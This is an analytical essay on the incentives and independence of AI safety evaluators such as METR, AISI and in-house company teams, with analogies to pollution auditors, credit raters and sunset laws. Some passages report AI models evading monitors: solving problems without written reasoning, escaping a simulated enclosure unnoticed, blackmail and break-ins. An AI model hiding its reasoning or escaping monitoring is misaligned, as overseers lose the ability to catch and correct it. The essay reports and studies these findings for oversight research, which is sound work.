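Political pressure on the network's members probably explains its new name. The guidance could be an early case of displacement, in which easily measured work replaces an intangible goal. Its writers themselves warn that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. But they also had an innocent reason to start with automated tests, because new evaluators are likely to run those first. The network plans to cover AI agents next. If it publishes several more guides over the next two or three years and they still leave out the same subjects, displacement will be the better explanation.

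### Claims that nobody can measure the danger

A problem can also stay open because nobody knows how to measure it. Evaluators stand to gain from that, but the difficulty can be real. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that faster releases and the cost of computing power were putting pressure on evaluators just as models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. An investigator therefore has to examine the technical reason behind each claim that a problem can't be measured.

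METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks and having the model try the same ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A week later, METR (2026) announced that it had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The changes narrowed the uncertainty ranges considerably.

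The improvement didn't last long. By early March the next model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost all of it. METR had also guessed how long a person would need for many of the longest tasks. Lee (2026), writing from outside METR, described the same problem in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* and thought METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete.

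Saturation does so much damage because a perfect score on a few tasks leaves a model's true success rate uncertain. Suppose a test has only five tasks that take people about 30 hours each. A model that succeeds at such tasks 55% of the time would complete all five in about one attempt in 20, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, so a perfect score can hardly distinguish it from a model that never fails. With 20 tasks, a perfect score would point to a success rate of at least 86% by the same standard, but the evaluator would have to pay experts for hundreds of hours of work to measure how long the tasks take people.

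In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that it needed longer tasks, and noted that programmers now often run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models kept improving exponentially on work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need human graders, who are slow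 and may disagree.

METR faces a different obstacle when it studies a company from inside. In the same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the data, but nobody else could check how it interpreted them.

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a system misbehaving, and reports that several of the properties it depends on are weakening.

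*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The article also describes a test in which researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

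Those figures come from a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. It refused to try to escape in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. AISI's report has no data on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

AISI had predicted a decline in oversight before it took these measurements. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts to set out how oversight was likely to get worse. Taylor added a personal view at the time that people had "pretty decent oversight" and could usually catch an AI that deliberately misbehaved. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties had weakened faster than they expected. Researchers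 who have predicted a decline have an interest in finding one. It helps that Taylor was willing to say in May that oversight was still fairly good, and that Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) independently reported in September that OpenAI's new model was better at avoiding monitoring.

Anthropic made its claim in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model, but it didn't say that Opus 4 had it. It called its decision to use the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

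Anthropic's tests of whether a model could help someone acquire a biological weapon stopped giving a clear answer with Opus 4. In one small trial, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic considered that uncomfortably close to its limits, but someone with a good written plan is still far from having a weapon. When models did badly on such tests, Anthropic could infer that they weren't dangerous, but a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous or only good at writing plans.

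### When "cannot rule out" is the right answer

If missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, even an unbiased evaluator will often have to say "we cannot rule it out", though to a sceptic this sounds like something a safety organization could say for ever.

Suppose that missing a real danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that the probability of danger is *p*. If the evaluator stays silent, the expected harm is 19*p*. If it warns, the expected harm is 1 − *p*, because the warning does harm only when it is false. The evaluator should warn if

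19*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/20, or 5%.

More generally, if a missed danger is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + *R*).

Getting below 5% requires a good test. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and passes 95% of the safe ones. It passes 4 dangerous models and 76 safe ones, so 5% of the models that pass are dangerous. This test only just reaches the threshold, and a slightly worse one could not rule out danger for any model.

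An unbiased evaluator that warns of unlikely dangers will raise many false alarms. If it warns of 100 dangers that each have a 10% probability, about 90 of the warnings will be false alarms, even though it was right to issue all of them. Because a high rate of false alarms can come from a low threshold for warning as well as from exaggeration, an investigator looking for bias towards alarm needs to know what probability the evaluator assigned to each danger. If it assigned 10% to each and only two of the 100 were real, it was very probably exaggerating, since chance would produce a result that extreme only about once in 500 times.

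The formula is also easy to abuse. Anyone who says that a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm gets a threshold of 0.1%, and hardly any test can rule out a danger at that level. The ratio should depend on what the warning will lead to. Extra safeguards cost a company some money and inconvenience some biologists. If banning the model when the danger isn't real would do five times as much harm as adding those safeguards, *R* falls from 19 to 3.8 and the threshold rises to 21%. A 10% chance of danger would then justify the safeguards but not the ban.

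### Signs that a claim is evasive

The formula shows only that "cannot rule out" may be honest. Some signs suggest that it isn't:

- The organization gives no bounds, so nobody can tell whether it means a 5% chance or a 50% chance, or how large the effect might be.
- It names no measurement that would settle the matter.
- It moves the threshold after a reassuring result.
- It doesn't ask for the access, money or data that it says it lacks.

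METR's claim shows few of these signs. METR publishes its ranges, even when they are very wide. It said in February that it needed longer tasks, and by November it had added some. It also has a good record of asking for what it lacks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, so it does sometimes come close to ruling a danger out. As for moving thresholds, METR did revise its finding that AI slowed programmers down, but it was open about how weak the new data were.

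Outsiders can also check METR's calculations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the time it takes for horizons to double hardly depends on the method, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data that would test one remaining source of bias, and whether METR supplies them will be a small test of its openness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that extrapolations based on METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for real work inside the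 company. This is a serious objection to the extrapolations but a much weaker one to METR's measurements.

AISI's claim has bounds for each test but none for how often models evade monitors in real use, which matters most. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) concedes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. AISI does name measurements that could later prove it wrong, since it can run the same tests on next year's models and see whether they have become easier to monitor. It has also set out which technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. The rate of evasion in real use would have to come from the companies, which hold the records of what their agents do. If AISI never asks for it, its claim will start to look more evasive.

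In its decision about Opus 4, Anthropic used a threshold it had published before the tests, and it accepted safeguards even though they took work and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. But it gave no overall probability that the model was dangerous, and no rule for combining the results of many tests into a verdict. Lack of access to the model can't excuse these gaps, because Anthropic developed it. Anthropic needed a trial in which beginners did real laboratory work, and Active Site ran one with models from about that time.

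Even that trial, with 153 participants, was too small to rule out a large effect. A trial would need about 870 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. In this case, "cannot rule out" was a fair description of the evidence in 2025, and it was still fair after a much better experiment.

### Whether a growing problem can have an end point

AI safety organizations study something that changes with every new model, so some of them could truthfully say each year that last year's result no longer applies. If that is always enough reason to continue, no evidence could ever end their work. Smallpox workers, by contrast, could count cases until there were none.

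An organization can finish part of its work even if the field never does, so the field's open-endedness doesn't fully excuse an organization that never declares success. Aviation regulators finish certifying a particular aircraft and don't start again unless the manufacturer changes it, even though the work of making flying safe never ends. An AI evaluator could similarly close its work on one model or one danger, and say in advance what would reopen it.

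For instance, the invented charity that tests whether AI helps people make biological weapons could promise to halve that programme if two trials in a row showed little benefit to beginners. Each trial would use the latest models with safeguards off, and would have to show that AI multiplied beginners' success rate at a laboratory task by less than 1.5, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range. The task would have to be one that many beginners manage. If 55% succeeded without AI and AI made no difference, a trial the size of Active Site's would have about a 79% chance of meeting the condition. In Active Site's actual trial, the upper end for growing cells was about 1.6, so the charity would not have halved the programme. The charity could also promise to restart the programme if a later model did much better on a cheaper test.

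Other partial conditions concern an organization's tools. An evaluator could plan to drop a test once all the leading models pass it, or to hand it over once another body has repeated its results without help, much as the river blindness programme left treatment to health ministries. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out aims for 2026 that could serve as a starting point, such as finding out how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with scale. A donor can check whether METR has met that aim, though METR would still need to say what it will stop doing once it has.

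People can disagree about whether a condition has been met even when it is numerical. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when progress in AI is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought that it already had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate is consistent with both positions. The same dispute would arise over an exit condition, so the condition should specify whether the central estimate or the whole range has to cross the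 threshold, and who decides.

The condition also has to measure the underlying threat. An AI organization that promised to close after three years without a disaster could repeat Sri Lanka's mistake with malaria, because its own safeguards might have prevented one. It would do better to base the promise on what models can do with the safeguards off, as in the charity's trials, or on how often people try to misuse the models.

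## Checking for pressure to report that risk is under control

A reassurance incentive tempts an organization to announce success too early. An evaluator can have this incentive even if it takes no money from the companies it tests.

An AI company decides which outsiders may test an unreleased model, how long they have and which internal records they see. Without that access, evaluators have much less to publish. If an evaluator embarrasses the company, the company can invite a different one next time. The evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the company. Safety teams inside the company already have access, but their managers have launch dates to meet, and a bad result can delay a launch.

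A simple calculation suggests where this pressure has the most effect. Suppose that access to a company is worth *V* to an evaluator and that a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by *h*. Publishing the harsh finding is worth *G* to the evaluator, because it protects the public and builds a reputation for honesty. The evaluator gains by softening the report if

*hV* > *G*.

If access is worth ten years of the evaluator's work and *h* is 5%, the evaluator loses the equivalent of half a year's work by publishing a harsh report. It would surely accept that loss if it found a model ready to help with mass murder. It might not accept it to publish evidence that the company's staff had skipped a safety procedure and got away with it. The pressure should therefore be strongest on findings that embarrass a company without showing any immediate danger, which are often the early warnings.

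### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

The best evidence that dependence changes what inspectors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. A scheme that began in 1996 required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to cause serious pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

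They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, which ran for two years. Plants no longer picked their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of cuts by the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely.

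Many of the auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them. Differences in honesty between firms therefore can't explain the result. Both sides of the dispute about AI evaluators have spent a great deal of effort on whether particular people are sincere, and in doing so they may overlook the effect of who chooses the evaluator.

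The experiment changed several things at once, and the fixed fee was higher than what plants usually paid, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the extra money and the repeated measurements. It also concerned a quantity that anyone with the right instrument can measure, so an engineer could expose an auditor's false reading the following week by taking another. The chance that people lose control of AI can't be measured this way, so a biased assessment would be harder to catch. On the other hand, a well-known AI evaluator has a public reputation to lose, while few people outside Gujarat had heard of these auditors.

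Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, provide a natural experiment. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that in those years Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose to about the same level. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis later found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded, although bad models of the housing market also contributed.

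Rating analysts often leave to work for the companies whose securities they rate or for the banks that sell those securities. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts rated their future employers more generously shortly before they moved. Kempf (2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities their future employer was selling. The prospect of an industry job can therefore encourage good work, because employers want skilled people, but letting someone assess the particular company they are about to join risks a biased assessment.

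### METR's money and friends

METR is the main test case in AI, since Amodei named it as the kind of evaluator he wanted inside AI companies. It depends on donations, and its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Transluce does allow gifts from such employees.

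METR's ban covers its employees but not every investor who helps fund it. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, partly funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR accepts grants that the fund recommends. This links METR's income to Anthropic's share price, but only weakly, because METR has many other donors with no stake in Anthropic.

Gyges argues that refusing cash means little when METR accepts free use of the companies' models. The companies supply it as tokens, the units in which they sell their models' output. Gyges thinks METR's tokens are worth millions of dollars, and METR describes them as "significant". But METR could probably afford to buy many tokens with the money it has raised from donors, whereas it can't buy access to unreleased models or companies' private records. If METR has a reassurance incentive, it probably comes mostly from its need for this access.

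Gyges also examines funding and family ties. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, funded the research centre that METR split off from. It later paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

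METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges responds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined after the investigation finished. That answers the most obvious objection, though a sceptic could still ask when discussions about the seat began.

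AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge what models can do. This explains the ties, and an outsider without such experience might miss a great deal. But it gives the public no reason to think that friendship leaves an assessment unaffected, since people who are blunt with their friends in private can still dislike embarrassing them in print.

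Gyges assumes that METR's staff earn nonprofit salaries, which would make a job at Anthropic very tempting. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which weakens the argument considerably. But base salaries don't include shares, which will make many Anthropic employees millionaires. When Curi wrote, an Anthropic employee had recently moved in the other direction, to METR.

### What METR may publish

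METR's publication terms matter at least as much as its relationships, and they changed during the autumn of 2026. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR was not paid for the work. It wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests over ten working days.

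Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed in October that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed the draft. This is only partly reassuring, because an evaluator that knows a company can veto its work may write a milder first draft, leaving the company nothing to remove. An outsider could not tell from the lack of redactions whether this had happened.

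As of November, Anthropic could still redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and state whether the findings depended on it. METR opened its assessment by disclosing how much Anthropic had removed, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR was also free to state its main conclusions about risk. Still, METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

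Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned against that kind of trust six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. On this view, talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. The lack of settled methods also makes it easier for friendship and access to influence a verdict.

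METR itself provides the plainest evidence that access affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, admits that the need for good working relationships influenced both the design of the process and smaller decisions. For instance, METR offered the companies a "silent exit", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. Companies also had supporting details removed, and METR's summary of redactions didn't always mention these removals. This roughly matches the calculation's prediction that most of the pressure would fall on details and minor criticisms.

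If a company leaves an assessment without disclosure, the published report could distort the overall picture even if every sentence in it were accurate. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, four have serious problems, and two of those four drop out quietly. The published share with serious problems falls from 40% to 25%. Nobody has shown that any company left METR's pilot because it had serious problems, but readers of such a report need to know how many companies started.

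METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI automating research in an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next such report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

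A threshold that triggers more safeguards is a good place to look for bias, because the Gujarat auditors' pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. An investigator should be suspicious if a company repeatedly rates its models slightly below such a threshold while outsiders think they have passed it, though a single disagreement isn't enough to show a pattern.

The months after the May review provide a rough test of *h*. Anthropic didn't drop METR after the criticism, and in October it began giving a METR team access like an employee's. This suggests that a critical review harms an evaluator less than Gyges fears. But Amodei had just publicly promised such access, and removing a known critic would have looked terrible. A little-known evaluator would not have had that protection. The episode also doesn't show what would happen after a report that stopped a launch.

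Under Anthropic's published criteria for independence, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has a good claim to financial independence, but operational independence is harder to claim for any evaluator that needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Anthropic also chose METR, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, although it doesn't pay METR.

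### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

METR helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal. Readers can check Bak-Coleman's criticism of it against several of its provisions.

Bak-Coleman starts with employment. AEF-1's checklist asks whether any staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company under test or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who holds a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites METR's November assessment, in which METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one of the evaluators was in talks with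 Anthropic about a job.

Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist question. But the same section of AEF-1 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and on any ordinary reading, that includes negotiating a job with the company. METR did disclose the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosure as his source, so this conflict came out even though the question missed it. In another of his examples, the conflict apparently didn't come out. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and according to Bak-Coleman the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. A specific question about past employers would have settled whether to disclose it, but a general requirement leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as a conflict.

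The second gap is that AEF-1 requires the company under test to have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator, but the clause doesn't mention control by a rival. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025 and OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. The Goodfire case therefore shows a gap in the wording but does not yet show abuse. The gap could also bias evaluators towards alarm, since a rival would benefit from a damaging report.

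Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This is his most serious point, though it is only partly a criticism of AEF-1. An evaluator can disclose that it wants future access, but every evaluator that works this way wants the same, and readers still wouldn't know which sentences to discount.

Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls the evaluations under AEF-1 "clearly captured". His examples show that the standard leaves out some obvious questions, but not that any finding changed. He makes a better argument in his earlier post, using METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Under that policy, staff should write down the full details of a conflict and how the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many reasonable outsiders would trust an assessment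 less if they learned that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company. How much less should depend on what that person did, such as whether they checked the arithmetic or wrote the conclusions.

### Safety teams inside the companies

In-house safety teams see far more than any outsider but are less free to talk about it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had been invited to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. A team with only a week to test will find less, even if no one orders it to hide anything.

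On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, though he regarded that communication as part of his job.

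Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to send or how. Outsiders would need to see the rule and the messages to judge. Knowing how OpenAI treated employees who shared equally sensitive information that made the company look good would also help. If it overlooked those cases, the rule was probably a pretext, but if it dismissed those employees too, its account would be much more credible.

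The dismissals may affect later reports whichever account is right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Their former colleagues now know that careless contact with an evaluator can get them fired, and many will conclude that it is safest to have very little contact. METR's assessments depend partly on what such employees tell it, so pressure inside a company can weaken an outside report even when the evaluator is not afraid to criticize the company.

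In-house teams do publish bad news. Anthropic's researchers published the blackmail study, and both Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had broken into real systems. The announcements are weaker evidence of candour than the study, because the victims might well have made the break-ins public anyway. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained publicly about its resources only when its leader was leaving. An investigator should therefore pay attention to what employees say once they no longer need the job, though people who leave in anger are not neutral either.

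### How an honest test can reassure too much

Dave and colleagues built a simulated market to study how tests, companies and customers influence one another. It has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs AI models play the developers, funders and regulator, and in others fixed rules determine the decisions. The market runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month.

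The developers don't know how much each test rewards abilities such as coding or safety, but they learn from their scores. Because the tests reward a different mix of abilities from the one customers need, a developer can raise its scores faster by working on what the tests reward. Scores then rise more than customer satisfaction, even if nobody in the simulation cheats or pressures the evaluator.

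The case study examines whether the evaluator should publish its test questions and weights or keep them secret. Secrecy, a popular defence against developers who train for a test, narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The case study varies secrecy and not the evaluator's dependence on developers, so it is only indirect evidence about capture. But it shows that independence wouldn't be enough to make a reassuring score reliable.

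The simulation also follows a common practice in public reporting by letting a developer's published score rise but never fall. Chance alone then makes a product look better over time. If a model's true score is 70 and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten tests will average about 73. A company that runs a safety test ten times and announces only the best result therefore misleads readers about the model, even though it reports that result accurately.

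Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. They set the customers' needs by hand and acknowledge that the gap partly follows from how they designed the market. Researchers would still have to find the same pattern in real scores before regulators should rely on it.

### Which way the pressure runs

Most AI safety organizations face pressure in both directions. The table gives a rough idea of the balance for each kind of organization. The last column is an inference from incentives, since nobody has measured the result.

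| Organization | Pull towards reassurance | Pull towards alarm | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | Shares, launch dates and managers | A bigger team if the danger looks large | Reassurance about its employer's models |
| Government institute | Companies' voluntary cooperation, and ministers who want investment | A budget that depends on ministers' concern | Varies with the government in office |
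| Independent evaluator | Access and jobs | Donors who fear AI | Reassurance about partner companies, alarm about AI in general |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Invitations from officials | Donors and members who fear AI | Alarm |
| Grant-maker | Wealth in AI shares | A reputation staked on the danger | Depends on its assets and its other causes |

The row for evaluators explains much of the contradictory criticism of METR. Bass accuses METR both of depending on Anthropic and of profiting from fear, while Gyges and Bak-Coleman concentrate on the dependence. These critics are often talking about different claims. An evaluator can overstate how dangerous AI will become in general, which would please anxious donors, and also be too kind about how one company is handling the danger, which would please the company that provides access.

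People on any side could have quoted from the two reports that METR published on 5 November. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees, and attributed much of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to help from AI. That is very bad news to someone who fears runaway AI, but it might have been a reason to buy for an investor two weeks before Anthropic's flotation. The companion review agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low.

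The finding was also awkward for the company, because Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still collecting data. A reader who had already decided that METR benefits from spreading fear, or that it protects Anthropic, could interpret all of this as support for that view. Who benefits from a finding is therefore weak evidence of bias, since almost any finding about a company this large will benefit somebody.

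The two biases can reinforce each other, so an evaluator with both won't necessarily end up near the truth. If the public hears that AI is extremely dangerous and that one company handles it unusually well, both messages encourage customers and officials to turn to that company. This is the most plausible version of Bass's theory, and it doesn't require anyone to coordinate the messages.

When the biases push in opposite directions on the same kind of question, they can cancel out in the totals but still make the individual verdicts less accurate. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models from partner companies and 100 from other companies, and 20 models in each group are dangerous. If the evaluator is unbiased, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models in each group and mistakenly flags 8 of the 80 safe ones. It issues 52 warnings in all and passes 4 dangerous models.

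Now suppose the evaluator is lenient with its partners and harsh with everyone else. It flags only 9 dangerous models and 4 safe ones from its partners, and 19 dangerous models and 20 safe ones from the others. It still issues 52 warnings, so a critic who counted them would find nothing wrong. But 12 dangerous models pass instead of 4, and 11 of the 12 belong to its partners. About 13% of the partners' models that pass are dangerous, compared with under 3% if the evaluator were unbiased.

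An investigator should group an evaluator's findings by company before counting them, and separate claims about present models from claims about the future. If the evaluator is lenient with partners, its verdicts on a company should become more favorable after the company grants access and less favorable after the company withdraws it, even when the models are about equally risky. A few such changes could easily have another cause, because closer access also gives evaluators better information. The comparison over time is most convincing when a second evaluator, with no access to lose, has examined the same model.

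## Designs that weaken the incentive

Once an investigator has found a bias, a funder or legislator can try to remove its cause by changing how long the organization lasts, what its staff gain by finishing their work, who judges the risk, or who chooses and pays the evaluator. People in other fields have tried most of these remedies. Many reduce one bias by strengthening the opposite one, so it matters which bias is doing more harm in each case.

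### Closing dates

Under a sunset clause, an agency must close by a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, so its supporters have to win a vote rather than its critics. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. The best-known reviews are in Texas, where most state agencies face one every 12 years. Before the deadline, the Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, examines whether the state still needs the agency.

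By the commission's own count, the Texas legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977 and merged or moved about 50 others. The commission has held roughly 500 reviews, so about one in twelve ended in abolition. It estimates that the reviews have gained the state budget around $1 billion, many times what they cost. But the commission has an interest in reporting a large gain, and it has no similar state without reviews to compare Texas with.

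Outside research on sunset laws is less encouraging. Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 12 of the 36 states that had adopted them had since repealed or suspended them, often because reviews took much of legislators' time and closed few sizable agencies. Sunset reviews often cover licensing boards, but in 2015 Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation. Researchers haven't settled whether sunset laws reduce total state spending. The reviews seem more useful for regularly asking agencies awkward questions than for closing them.

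A closing date can also endanger a body that everyone needs. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Nobody wanted to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor had held up the renewal to force a special session on unrelated bills, and the governor called one. A government AI institute would be easy to use as leverage in the same way, because few voters would notice its absence. It would also have a reason to publish its most frightening findings in the year before a renewal vote. A legislature can limit both dangers by having an outsider write the review and by giving an expired body a year to wind down, as Texas does, which leaves time to reverse an accidental closure.

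Deadlines for individual decisions have worse side effects. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which in return aims to decide on most new drugs by set dates. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later or to receive severe safety warnings. The agency's staff disputed some of the data. But a reviewer out of time may well find it easier to approve a drug than to explain a delay, and an evaluator with a week until a model's launch is in a similar position.

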